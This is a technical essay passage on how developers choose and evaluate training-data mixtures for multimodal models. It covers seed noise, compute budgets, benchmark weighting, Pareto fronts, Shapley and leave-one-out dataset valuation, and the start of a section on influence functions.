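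Training on each mixture with several seeds helps show whether such a gap is real. Suppose runs on the same mixture have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a 1-point lead could easily be luck. With three seeds for each mixture, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 0.4 points.

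The 640 GPU-hours that mlfoundations reports for its 2-billion-parameter model, trained on 25 billion tokens, give a basis for estimating the cost. If cost is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, comparing three mixtures would cost roughly:

| Experiment | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest scale only (1 billion parameters, 6.25 billion tokens), one seed | 3 | 240 |
| Three scales, doubling both parameters and tokens each time, one seed | 9 | 5,040 |
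| The same three scales, three seeds | 27 | 15,120 |
| Every combination of three model sizes and three budgets, one seed | 27 | 11,760 |
| Every combination, three seeds | 81 | 35,280 |
| For comparison: one 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens | 1 | 20,480 |

The small models would cost somewhat more than this in practice, because the vision encoder doesn't shrink with the language model.

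The least compute-intensive experiment uses about 1% as much compute as the large run, but it would have given the wrong answer in DataComp-VLM. Running three scales with three seeds each uses about three quarters as much compute as the large run. Repeating seeds only at the two smaller scales would reduce this to 7,440 GPU-hours, if the noise is similar at the largest of the three.

Varying model size and token budget separately takes more compute, but it shows which of the two changes the ranking of mixtures. If only the budget matters, the developer can compare mixtures using long runs of a small model. If only model size matters, short runs of the full-size model are the better proxy.

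Even with matched repetition, a full search takes a lot of computing. Zhou and colleagues estimate that one short run uses about 6% of the target run's tokens. Their proxies were as large as the target model, so testing ten mixtures would take about 60% as much computing as the target run. Adding the second budget that they needed for three datasets would raise this to about 190%. A smaller proxy would need less computing, but in their experiments model size also changed the best mixture.

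Such work takes a lot of computing time. EuroHPC JU awarded the DataComp-VLM project about 330,000 GPU-hours, counting four GPUs per node, on an older type of GPU than the H100. The award covered a planned study of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, including tests of filters as well as mixtures.

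## What should a mixture be chosen to improve?

Two developers with the same datasets, model size and token budget can need different mixtures, because the best mixture depends on the target. In the earlier two-dataset example, 80/20 gave the lowest loss on one target. For a second target on which dataset 1 helps half as much and dataset 2 twice as much, the same formula gives 20/80. Most searches optimize a loss or an average of benchmark scores, and both involve choices that can change which mixture comes out best.

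### Loss on which data?

Shukor and colleagues chose the SlimPajama text mixture described earlier for its low predicted average loss. They chose another for its low predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that developers use to align models. They didn't train on OpenHermes and used it only to compare mixtures, reasoning that a model that predicts such text well should also do well on later tasks.

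The 7-billion-parameter models trained on these two mixtures, on uniform weights and on SlimPajama's original proportions scored as follows:

| Mixture | MMLU (broad knowledge) | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | CORE (median of many language tasks) | ARC-challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes | 37 | 67 | 58 | 40 |
| Lowest predicted average loss | 32 | 60 | 56 | 40 |
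| Uniform | 30 | 46 | 53 | 40 |
| Original proportions | 25 | 51 | 52 | 43 |

Each of the two chosen mixtures had the lowest loss on its own target, but the one chosen for average loss scored 5 points lower on MMLU. An average over training datasets counts source code and Wikipedia equally, regardless of what questions the model will be asked later.

The choice of target mattered on only some benchmarks. On five others, all four models scored within 2 points of each other. Scores varied most on BoolQ, but the model trained on the uniform mixture scored 46, which is below chance for yes/no questions, so some of that gap may come from how the models answered.

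The method also relies on a lower loss leading to better results later. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) tested this on language models of identical size and found that perplexity, the exponential of the loss, poorly predicted their performance after fine-tuning. For commonsense reasoning, predictions from perplexity had an error rate of 69.4%, compared with 31.3% for the best alternative measure. Those models probably differed in more than their data, so loss may be a better predictor when only the mixture changes.

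### How an average picks the winner

Benchmark scores are closer to what developers want, but averaging them means deciding how much each skill counts. The 2-billion-parameter DataComp-VLM model led the FineVision model by 1.1 points on the core tasks, and mlfoundations also lists the scores by category:

| Category | FineVision | DCVLM-Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General understanding | 55.3 | 62.3 | +7.0 |
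| Knowledge | 62.6 | 60.5 | −2.1 |
| Reading text and charts (OCR) | 51.9 | 45.8 | −6.1 |
| Vision-centred tasks | 45.8 | 47.3 | +1.5 |
| Multilingual | 40.6 | 44.2 | +3.6 |
| Text only | 46.3 | 47.8 | +1.5 |

With equal weight on the six categories, DCVLM-Baseline beats FineVision by 0.9 points. It loses by 0.1 if OCR counts double, by 0.85 if OCR counts triple, and by 0.3 if general understanding is left out. At this scale, FineVision is therefore the better choice for a developer building a tool to read invoices, and DCVLM-Baseline is better for one building a general multilingual assistant. The 5.4-point lead that Farina and colleagues report for their 8-billion-parameter model would be harder to reverse, but an overall average doesn't show which categories produced it.

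The problem is common. Without DocVQA, MixAtlas would have lost its lead over RegMix on Qwen2.5-7B.

Developers also tend to improve most on the benchmarks they aim at. In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, scores rose by 15.4 points on the 11 benchmarks that had guided DatologyAI's curation and by 7.2 points on the nine that hadn't. Without the object-finding and spatial tests, the gains were 4.8 and 2.3 points, still about two to one. Benchmarks that weren't used to choose the mixture therefore give a fairer estimate of what it achieves.

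### Different data for classification and retrieval

Ghosh built two samplers that select different training data from the same pool, depending on the target. The method, Concept-Aware Batch Sampling, trains contrastive models like CLIP on the 128 million labelled pairs described earlier. At every training step, it draws 20,480 pairs at random, scores them and trains on the 4,096 highest-scoring pairs.

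One sampler is for classification, where a model has to tell many kinds of object apart, including rare ones. A random sample of 4,096 ImageNet test images mostly showed a single object. Ghosh's classification sampler therefore favours pictures of concepts that the current batch lacks. A picture's score is the average, over its concepts c, of

(t − n_c)/t + 1/F_c,

where t is the target number of pictures per concept, n_c is the number already in the batch and F_c is the number among the 20,480 candidates. A concept that has reached its target scores zero.

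The other sampler is for retrieval, where a model matches pictures with descriptions. The MSCOCO images used to test retrieval usually show several objects, and the sampler scores each picture by how many concepts it contains.

Suppose the target is 10 pictures per concept. The batch already has nine dogs and two lighthouses, and the candidates include 400 dogs and five lighthouses. The two samplers then score three pictures as follows:

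| Picture | Classification score | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | 0.10 | 1 |
| A lighthouse | 1.00 | 1 |
| A dog beside a lighthouse | 0.55 | 2 |

The classification sampler prefers the lighthouse alone, and the retrieval sampler prefers the picture with both.

With the same number of training examples, the classification sampler raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.3% to 21.9% for a CLIP model and from 17.2% to 24.1% for a SigLIP model, a close relative of CLIP. The retrieval sampler improved retrieval by up to 9.1 points. Not every classification score improved. When the CLIP model trained on rewritten captions, its scene recognition score fell from 43.1 to 42.8.

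### Can benchmarks measure such small differences?

Many of the gaps between mixtures are only one or two points, and two runs on the same mixture can differ by that much. In DatologyAI's tests, the standard deviation across random seeds was 2.47 points per capability for models trained on uncurated data and 0.82 for models trained on curated data.

If the DataComp-VLM categories vary by similar amounts, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.5 points. The 7.0-point lead on general understanding and the 6.1-point deficit on OCR are probably real, but the 1.5-point leads could easily be due to chance. If the categories vary independently, the standard deviation for the six-category average would be about 0.5 to 1.4 points, so the overall lead of 0.9 points is less well established than the trade-off between general understanding and OCR.

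Leaked test questions can also distort the comparison. If a dataset contains images from a benchmark, raising the dataset's weight makes the model see those images more often. The score may then rise even though the model has learned nothing that transfers, which makes the dataset look more useful than it is. A small leak can be enough, since the 0.19% of documents that DatologyAI removed would be about 19,000 examples in a collection of 10 million. Developers need to remove leaks from every dataset before they compare mixtures.

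A model can also answer some benchmark questions without looking at the picture, from general knowledge or from clues in the wording. On these questions, a mixture's text can raise the score even when the developer wants to measure vision. DatBench, DatologyAI's own test suite, leaves out such questions, along with mislabelled and ambiguous ones. DatologyAI's curated 2-billion-parameter model gained 11.3 points on DatBench, close to its 11.7 on the public benchmarks, so little of the improvement can come from questions that don't need the image.

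Answer format is another difficulty, and the two teams handle it in opposite ways. DatBench makes questions free-form where it can, which stops models from scoring by guessing. Xie and colleagues make them multiple-choice where they can, so that the test can measure the knowledge of a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions.

Multiple-choice questions make differences between models look smaller. If a model knows a fraction p of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it scores p + (1 − p)/4 on average. Models that know 40% and 50% of the answers would score 55% and 62.5%, so a 10-point difference in knowledge becomes 7.5 points. Free-form questions avoid this, but they can give a very low score to a model that understands the picture but answers in the wrong format, as may have happened when Qwen2-7B scored 3.5 on DocVQA.

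### Does instruction data win because it resembles the tests?

Instruction data has the same form as most benchmarks, so a sceptic could argue that instruction-heavy mixtures such as DCVLM-Baseline outperform others by giving the model practice with the test format. The 2-billion-parameter model's scores are open to this objection because they were measured straight after pretraining. mlfoundations warns that the model has had no instruction tuning and may not follow instructions reliably.

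The multiple-choice testing that Xie and colleagues use answers part of the objection, because a model that only has to pick an option gains less from knowing how long an answer should be or how to phrase it. But a model trained on thousands of chart questions has still practised the task itself. Models can also practise the multiple-choice format, and some benchmarks can't be converted to it.

Comparing models after fine-tuning is a better control. A developer pretrains one model on an instruction-heavy mixture and another on a caption-heavy one, then fine-tunes both on the same instruction data. Both models have now learned how to answer, so any remaining gap must come from something else. One aim of the DataComp-VLM project was to test this.

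Earlier experiments of this kind found that pretraining data still made a difference after fine-tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter test by Keh and colleagues, the model that had seen captions during pretraining still led after both models had the same fine-tuning. But the ranking of mixtures can change. In MM1, captions alone did worst on few-shot tests with eight examples but best after fine-tuning. *The Magic Correlations*, a study of language models, likewise found that how reliably results carry over from pretraining to fine-tuning varies widely. A developer who will fine-tune the model should therefore compare mixtures after fine-tuning.

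This control only partly answers the objection, because it can rule out answer style as the explanation but not training on similar tasks. The largest DataComp-VLM run may have used about 140 billion tokens of instruction data, far more than most fine-tuning sets contain. A model trained that much on tasks such as reading charts would probably stay ahead after a short round of fine-tuning.

*Demystifying Supervision Data Generalization in Multimodal LMs* examined 14 vision-language datasets covering seven tasks and found that how similar a dataset seemed to a task did not reliably predict how much it helped. The effect depended more on the specific dataset than on its category. This is some evidence against the claim that any test-like data would win, but it isn't conclusive, because the study compared subjects, such as text-heavy and vision-centred images, and the sceptic's complaint is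 about the question-and-answer format.

Training on tasks similar to those in a benchmark is a flaw only if the benchmark differs from what users will ask. One way to check is to test the model on requests unlike those in benchmarks. The DatologyAI team gave its models about 1,100 open-ended queries, including scene descriptions and brand recognition, and found the curated model's answers more honest and more specific than the uncurated model's. This is evidence that the curation helped, though it doesn't show which part of the data was responsible.

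### Keeping several good mixtures

A developer with several targets can compare mixtures without first combining the targets into one score. Mixture A dominates mixture B if A is at least as good on every target and better on at least one. Removing every dominated mixture leaves the non-dominated set, also called the Pareto front. At 2 billion parameters, FineVision and DCVLM-Baseline both belong to this set, since each beats the other on at least one target.

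The two-dataset example shows how this works. These are the parts of the loss that depend on the mixture, for the two targets at the start of this section:

| Mixture (dataset 1 / dataset 2) | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 64 / 36 | 0.227 | 0.250 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.224 | 0.280 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.226 | 0.316 |

The 80/20 mixture dominates 90/10, so no developer who cares only about these two targets should choose 90/10. Every mixture from 20/80 to 80/20 is non-dominated. A developer who weights both targets equally would choose 50/50, and one who weights target 1 three times as heavily as target 2 would choose about 64/36. Moving away from the best mixture for one target raises the loss on that target only slightly at first. For example, moving from 80/20 to 64/36 raises the loss on target 1 by 0.004 and lowers it on target 2 by 0.030.

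Weighted averages can miss good compromises when the targets are benchmark scores. Suppose mixture A scores 60 and 40 on two tests, B scores 40 and 60, and C scores 49 on both. For each mixture, no other mixture matches or beats it on both tests. Yet no choice of weights selects C, because A or B always averages at least 50. A developer who needs at least 45 on both tests would have to set that score as a minimum instead.

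The ablation by Xie and colleagues gives a real set of recipes. Averaging their 16 benchmarks by domain gives:

| Recipe | General | Knowledge and hallucination | Text and documents | Maths and logic | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 65.7 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 29.3 | 51.8 |
| Bee's published ratios | 65.3 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 26.7 | 50.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's published ratios | 66.3 | 66.6 | 62.9 | 29.8 | 51.3 |
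| Searched category weights | 65.2 | 66.8 | 62.3 | 31.8 | 52.2 |
| Searched weights plus new division within categories | 67.0 | 67.2 | 64.2 | 32.7 | 51.7 |

None of the first four recipes matches or beats another in every domain. Bee's ratios aren't the best in any domain, but a developer who cared only about knowledge and documents, and equally about both, would pick them over the other three.

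The fifth recipe dominates both published ones. It does not dominate proportional sampling, which beats it on video by about 0.05 points, or the searched category weights, which beat it there by 0.5 points. These gaps are too small to act on. If the developer treats any gap under one point as a tie, the fifth recipe is at least as good as all the others in every domain and is the single winner.

The number of targets matters as well. If the five recipes are compared on the 16 separate benchmarks instead of the five domains, all of them are non-dominated, because each is the best on at least one benchmark. A long list of targets therefore rules out almost no recipes, and a developer has to choose a few targets that matter.

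A mixture can also be chosen to reduce the computing needed to run the model. At all three sizes, DatologyAI's curated models scored higher than its uncurated ones and used less computing per response. Its curated 4-billion-parameter model averaged 68.7% while using 3.3 times less computing per response than Qwen3-VL-4B.

*CLIVO* (2026) learns a validation objective and uses it to weight clusters of instruction data. This could spare developers from setting each benchmark's weight by hand, but they would still have to decide what the learned objective should predict.

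## What does it mean to say that a dataset contributed to performance?

A dataset's contribution is the difference it makes to a score, so the size of the contribution depends on what the model is compared with. The same caption collection can contribute 40 points, 19 points or 1 point to the same finished model under three reasonable measures.

### The value function

Let S be a set of datasets and v(S) the score of a model trained only on those datasets. The value function v comes from cooperative game theory, where it gives the amount a group of players can earn together. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a "data valuation game" in which the players are single training examples and the payoff is how well the model fits the test data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, also allow a player to be a set of examples, which is the case that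 matters for mixtures.

Ghorbani and Zou stress that the value of a piece of training data depends on the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the training set. A caption collection therefore has no fixed value that a developer could reuse for another model.

Suppose A and B are nearly identical caption collections and C is a collection of interleaved documents. Models trained on each combination score as follows:

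| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A, or B | 40 |
| C | 30 |
| A and B | 42 |
| A and C, or B and C | 60 |
| A, B and C | 61 |

### Alone, leave-one-out and Shapley value

The simplest measure of a dataset's contribution is the score of a model trained on that dataset alone, which is 40 for A, 40 for B and 30 for C. This measure suits a developer who can use only one dataset. It ignores the effects of combining datasets, and the three scores add up to 110, while the model trained on all three scores 61.

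Leave-one-out is the loss in score when one dataset is missing and the rest remain:

v(all datasets) − v(all datasets except i).

The removal experiments on Flamingo and COSMO measured this. In the example, removing A or B alone lowers the score by 1 point (61 − 60), and removing C lowers it by 19 (61 − 42). These numbers help a developer decide whether to drop one dataset, but they mislead a developer who wants to drop two. Removing both A and B lowers the score by 31 points, not 2, because each largely makes up for the absence of the other.

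The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each dataset's gain over every order in which the datasets could join the training set. A comes first in two of the six orders and adds 40 points each time. It adds 2 points when it joins B alone, 30 when it joins C alone, and 1 in each of the two orders where it comes last. The average is (40 + 40 + 2 + 30 + 1 + 1)/6 = 19. B also gets 19, and C gets 23.

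| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40 | 40 | 30 | 110 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 19 | 21 |
| Shapley value | 19 | 19 | 23 | 61 |

For n datasets, the formula is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out dataset i, |S| is the number of datasets in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. The formula averages the gain within each set size and then across sizes. For A, the averages are 40 for joining nothing, 16 for joining one dataset and 1 for joining two, and their mean is again 19.

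The Shapley value is suited to dividing credit or money. Ghorbani and Zou were thinking of patients who might be paid for their medical records. A company that licensed A, B and C could split a fixed payment among their owners in the ratio 19:19:23.

### The fairness conditions

Ghorbani and Zou list three conditions that a fair value should meet:

- A dataset that never changes the score, whatever other data it joins, gets zero.
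- Two datasets that always change the score by the same amount get the same value.
- If the score is the sum of two scores, such as one for captioning and one for reading charts, a dataset's value is the sum of its values for each.

Leave-one-out meets all three conditions, contrary to their claims that it does not and that only the Shapley formula does, up to a constant multiplier. Removing a dataset that never changes the score has no effect, removing either of two interchangeable datasets changes the score by the same amount, and the change in the sum of two scores is the sum of the changes in each.

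Singling out the Shapley value requires a fourth condition. The values must sum to the total gain, v(all datasets) − v(no data), as the economist Lloyd Shapley's original 1953 result required. In the example, only the Shapley values sum to 61.

Because of this condition, the values depend on the score without any data. If the benchmark used multiple-choice questions with four options, an untrained model would get about 25 points by guessing. The values would then have to sum to 36, and each would fall by 8.3 points, to 10.7 for A and B and 14.7 for C. The leave-one-out values would not change. With late-fusion models, a developer also has to decide what to count as the score before any multimodal training.

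### Where Shapley values mislead

A dataset can have a high Shapley value and still be easy to replace. A's value is 19 points, but removing it lowers the score by 1. Choosing datasets by Shapley value can also produce a worse mixture. Suppose C were weaker, so that C alone scored 20, C with either A or B scored 52, and all three scored 53. The Shapley values would be 19.3 for A and B and 14.3 for C. A developer who had room for two datasets and chose by Shapley value would keep A and B and score 42, but A and C would score 52.

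*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) states that Data Shapley is increasingly recognised as a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

Values also depend on how developers divide the pool. In the original example, A would be worth 35 points and C 25 if B did not exist. Adding B, a near-copy of A, therefore cuts A's value almost in half without changing A. If the developer listed A and B as a single caption dataset, it would be worth 36.5 points, slightly less than the combined 38 they get when listed separately. C's value would rise from 23 to 24.5.

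*Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls the dependence of an example's value on one fixed dataset a fundamental limitation. One proposed remedy is to average that value over many training sets drawn from the same distribution. This suits single examples better than the datasets in a mixture, because researchers don't draw further versions of a pool like DataComp-VLM at random.

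In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou valued whole data sources. They trained models to predict cancer diagnoses from UK Biobank records, which came from 22 health centres. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that adding its patients' records made the model worse on average. Older people are more likely to get colon cancer, but in the Nottingham records, diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou think this probably explains the negative value.

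### The slope of the score

A developer adjusting a mixture usually wants to know whether a dataset should get a little more weight. That depends on the slope of the score, which is ordinarily the change in score per unit of extra weight with everything else held fixed. In a mixture, though, raising one weight means lowering at least one other.

Suppose a developer has fitted a formula s(h) to proxy runs, and gᵢ is its slope with respect to hᵢ when the other weights are left alone. If the extra weight for dataset i comes from the other datasets in shares dⱼ that sum to 1, the real slope is

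gᵢ − (sum of dⱼgⱼ over the other datasets).

Take a mixture of 50% captions, 30% interleaved documents and 20% text, with g equal to 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40 points per percentage point. Giving interleaved documents one more percentage point then has these effects:

| Source of the extra weight | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Captions | +0.20 |
| Captions and text, in proportion to their weights | +0.11 |
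| Text | −0.10 |

The same increase in the share of interleaved documents helps or hurts performance depending on which datasets' shares shrink to make room for it. Adding the same number to every dataset's g would change none of these results, so only the differences in g between datasets are meaningful.

A slope is also a poor guide to how much removing a dataset would raise the loss. At the best mixture, every dataset with a positive weight has a slope of zero, but in the earlier two-dataset example, dropping the second dataset from the best mixture raised the loss by 0.026.

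### What happens to the removed tokens

When applied to pretraining, the value function specifies which datasets a model trains on, but not the total number of tokens or each dataset's share of them. Removing a dataset frees part of the token budget, and a developer can do three things with it.

Suppose a run uses 60 billion caption tokens and 40 billion interleaved tokens, and the developer removes the interleaved documents:

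| Rule | New training run | What changes besides the missing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the tokens | 60 billion caption tokens | The run is 40% shorter |
| Hand them to the remaining data | 100 billion caption tokens | Captions repeat more often |
| Replace them with new data | 60 billion caption tokens and 40 billion from another dataset | The result depends on the substitute |

Removing a dataset's tokens without replacing them gives the dataset credit for its size. Under the ordinary scaling law, with the exponents that Khandelwal and colleagues fitted, a 40% shorter run raises the data term of the loss by 19% for text and 30% for images. A dataset that supplied 40% of the tokens would therefore appear to contribute that much even if it were only as good as the rest.

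Reassigning a removed dataset's training tokens to the remaining data keeps compute roughly constant, but it can exaggerate the removed dataset's contribution when the remaining data is scarce, because that data is repeated more. With 30 billion unique caption tokens, the repetition ratio in the example rises from 2 to 3.3. In the fits by Khandelwal and colleagues, a third pass over image data was worth only 23% as much as a pass over fresh data. If several datasets remain, the developer also has to choose how to divide the tokens among them.

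Replacing a dataset's tokens with tokens from another dataset shows whether the first is better than that particular alternative. Developers often face this choice in practice, since a developer who declines to license one caption collection will probably use another.

Flamingo's score fell 9.8 points when Alayrac and colleagues removed the image-text pairs from its training data, but only 4.3 points when they replaced the pairs with a public collection. Having captions at all therefore mattered more than twice as much to the model as having DeepMind's own captions instead of public ones.

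### The rules behind published removal experiments

Alayrac and colleagues do not say whether other data replaced the removed dataset in the Flamingo ablations. They trained for 1 million gradient steps, each on a batch from one dataset. An update combined one batch from every dataset, so with four datasets that makes 250,000 updates "for the base model". The wording suggests that a model with fewer datasets also got 1 million steps, and so more updates. If so, the remaining datasets took over the removed dataset's steps. Without M3W, for example, each of the other three would have supplied about 333,000 batches instead of 250,000.

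The alternative is that every model got 250,000 updates and the removed batches simply disappeared. The reported time per update shows how different the two readings are. The table gives estimated training time relative to the full model:

| Removed data | Seconds per update (full model: 1.74) | If all models had 250,000 updates | If all models had 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3W interleaved documents | 1.02 | 59% | 78% |
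| Image-text pairs (ALIGN and LTIP) | 0.95 | 55% | 109% |
| Video-text pairs | 1.42 | 82% | 109% |

Under either reading, the model without M3W trained for less time than the full one. The shorter training may explain part of its 17-point drop, but probably not most of it, because the drop is so large.

Wang and colleagues don't state whether they kept COSMO's training budget fixed when they removed a dataset. Time per iteration fell from 4.9 seconds to 3.3 without interleaved documents, 4.5 without image-text pairs, and 4.6 without video. Each update therefore processed less data, and nothing indicates that they ran extra updates to compensate. The removal experiments on both models support the claim that interleaved documents mattered a lot, but neither measures a dataset's contribution at a known, fixed budget.

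### Admitting one dataset under three rules

DecoupleMix includes a direct test of how much the rule matters. Xie and colleagues added one dataset for reading text in images (OCR) to the training pool of their 4-billion-parameter proxy model. This is leave-one-out in reverse, with the score before the dataset was added as the baseline.

Adding a dataset can change the category shares, the division of tokens within a category, and the total token budget all at once. One rule fixes the category shares and the budget. When a new dataset enters the OCR category under this rule, a formula based on quality and difficulty divides that category's tokens again.

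They compared this with two simpler rules. Stacking adds the new dataset to the pool, so the OCR category grows. Displacement keeps the OCR category's share fixed, so the new dataset takes share from other OCR datasets, but the formula doesn't determine how much. Xie and colleagues write that stacking changes the effective budget, but also that all the runs had the same token budget, so the extra OCR tokens probably came from other categories.

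Averaging their 16 benchmark scores by domain gives these changes, in points:

| Domain | Their own rule | Stacking | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR and documents | +0.3 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| General | −0.1 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| Knowledge and hallucination | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Maths and logic | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Video | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Average of 16 benchmarks | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

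Xie and colleagues find that the same dataset looks five times as useful for OCR under stacking as under their own rule, which keeps the OCR share fixed. They attribute the gap to the larger OCR share under stacking, which mixes the value of the new dataset with the value of having more OCR data in general. Their rule separates the two, but it also makes a good result harder to achieve, because a new dataset can help only if it is better than the OCR data it displaces. The test therefore can't show whether the model simply needs more OCR data.

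Xie and colleagues also suggest using the formula as a first screen that needs no extra compute, rejecting any dataset that gets no tokens. But the entropy term gives every available dataset at least a tiny weight, so a developer would have to set a cut-off.

### Differences smaller than the noise

Xie and colleagues list one score per benchmark for each rule, without error bars. The best available guide to seed noise is the set of DatologyAI experiments in *20/20 Vision Language Models*. The standard deviation on OCRBench, one of the benchmarks in the DecoupleMix OCR domain, was 0.2 to 1.4 points across six combinations of model size and data. For the average over 20 benchmarks, it was 0.0 to 1.4 points.

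If each of the three OCR benchmarks has a standard deviation of 0.7 points and they vary independently, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the OCR average. The gains of 0.3 and 0.5 are smaller than that, while the 1.5-point gain from stacking is about two and a half times as large and may be real. The changes in the overall average, from −0.3 to +0.2, are all within the noise if that average has a standard deviation of 0.3, a typical value for DatologyAI's curated models.

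The DecoupleMix scores support the same conclusion. Under the team's own rule, OCRBench rose by 1.1 points and InfoVQA, a test on infographics, by 0.4, while the chart test CharXiv fell by 0.7. Maths and logic gained twice as much as OCR. Xie and colleagues suggest that reading text helps with maths problems. That is possible, but random variation could produce the same pattern. Under displacement, RealWorldQA fell by 5.7 points, which accounts for half of the drop in the general domain, although only the OCR data had changed.

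Other studies suggest that small gaps deserve this kind of caution:

- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained one language-model fine-tuning recipe with different seeds. Scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from a test with 1,000 questions.
- *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter vision-language models with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 points. All three seeds used the same data order, so the full variation is probably larger.

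Adding a dataset changes when the model sees the rest of the data, so fixing the random seed doesn't remove the noise from a test of whether to include that dataset. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures seed noise and data-order noise separately by retraining, but describes this as too compute-intensive for large models. It proposes using the variation among the last few checkpoints of one run instead. This takes much less compute, but it can't show what result a second run would have produced.

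Detecting a true gain of 0.2 points takes many runs. If the average varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, a developer needs about 18 runs with the new dataset and 18 without it to bring the standard deviation of the difference down to 0.1. A run on 2.5 billion tokens takes about 120 GPU-hours, so the 36 runs would take about 4,320 GPU-hours, more than the 3,500 that Xie and colleagues used for all their experiments.

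### The cost of exact values

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the score of every subset of the pool. The 160 datasets that Farina and colleagues collected have 2¹⁶⁰ subsets, or about 10⁴⁸, so nobody can train a model on each one.

Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling. They put the datasets in a random order, add them one at a time, train a model after each addition, and record each gain. They repeat this with new orders and average the gains. To save training runs, they stop adding data once the score is close to that of the full pool and count the remaining gains as zero.

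Sampling is still expensive for pretraining, partly because of noise. If the full model scores about 61 points, the average value of 160 datasets is under 0.4 points. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points per run, one measured gain has a standard deviation of 0.7, so averaging it down to 0.1 takes about 50 orders. The table assumes 80 GPU-hours per run, the earlier estimate for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 6.25 billion tokens:

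| Measure for 160 datasets | Training runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each dataset alone | 160 | 12,800 |
| Leave-one-out, one seed | 161 | 12,880 |
| Shapley value, 50 random orders | About 8,000 | 640,000 |
| Shapley value, every subset | About 10⁴⁸ | – |

The sampled version would take about twice as much computing time as EuroHPC JU awarded the whole DataComp-VLM project. Stopping each order early would reduce the computing time, but the tolerance would have to be larger than the noise, so many datasets would get a value of zero. The leave-one-out runs are feasible but nearly useless with one seed, because removing one of 160 datasets usually changes the score less than changing the seed does.

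Computing exact contribution values is practical when the data is split into a few large groups. The four data types in the DataComp-VLM pool have 15 non-empty combinations, and training a model on each would take 1,200 GPU-hours with one seed or 3,600 with three. Before training the first model, the developer would still have to choose a token budget and a rule for dividing it among the data types in each combination.

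## Can a dataset's contribution be estimated without retraining?

Measuring every dataset's contribution by retraining takes too much compute when the pool is large, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate contributions from one trained model or a few. Most of these methods, called data attribution, score each training example for its effect on a chosen output, such as the loss on a test question. Adding up the scores of a dataset's examples gives an estimate for the whole dataset.

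### Checking an estimate against retrained models

The usual check is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed. It takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test example.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
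4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

A score of 1 means the predictions rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they are no better than chance. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half the training data, and trained five models on each subset to average out the effect of the random seed.

The LDS doesn't measure the size of an effect. Suppose the predicted losses for four subsets are 2.10, 2.14, 2.11 and 2.18, and the actual losses are 2.3, 2.9, 2.5 and 2.7. The rank correlation is 0.8, even though the range of the actual losses is more than seven times as wide as that of the predicted losses.

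The LDS also provides little information about mixtures. If a dataset supplies 100,000 of a million examples, a random half of the data will contain about 50,000 of them, give or take 150. The dataset's share therefore stays within about a tenth of a percentage point of 10% in nearly every subset. A method can score well without being tested on what happens when the whole dataset is removed.

### Influence functions

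An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. In the form that Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, use, removing example i changes an output f by approximately

∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ).

Here θ is the trained model's parameters, and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss, which measures how sensitive that loss is to each parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves. Multiplying by its inverse converts the gradient into a change in the parameters, which move far in directions where the total loss curves little and hardly at all where it curves sharply. The last factor, ∇f, converts that change into a change in the output.

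The Hessian requires the most computing resources. For a single layer with a 2,000 by 2,000 table of weights, it has 4 million rows and 4 million columns, or 16 trillion entries. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and estimates its curvature from two 2,000 by 2,000 tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the strength of the curvature in each direction using the gradients of individual examples, as Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*. The result can be reused for any number of training and test examples, but the program still has to compute a gradient for every training example it scores.

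The formula is accurate for models whose loss has a single smooth minimum, such as logistic regression. Neural networks don't meet this condition, and Park and colleagues found that influence functions did much worse than their own method on the LDS.

### Adding up a whole dataset

The formula describes small changes, but a dataset is a large group of examples. A model with one parameter shows the resulting error. The model's loss on an example with value y is ½(θ − y)², so the best θ is the average of the training values. Dataset A has five examples with the value 7, and dataset B has five with the value 3, so θ = 5.

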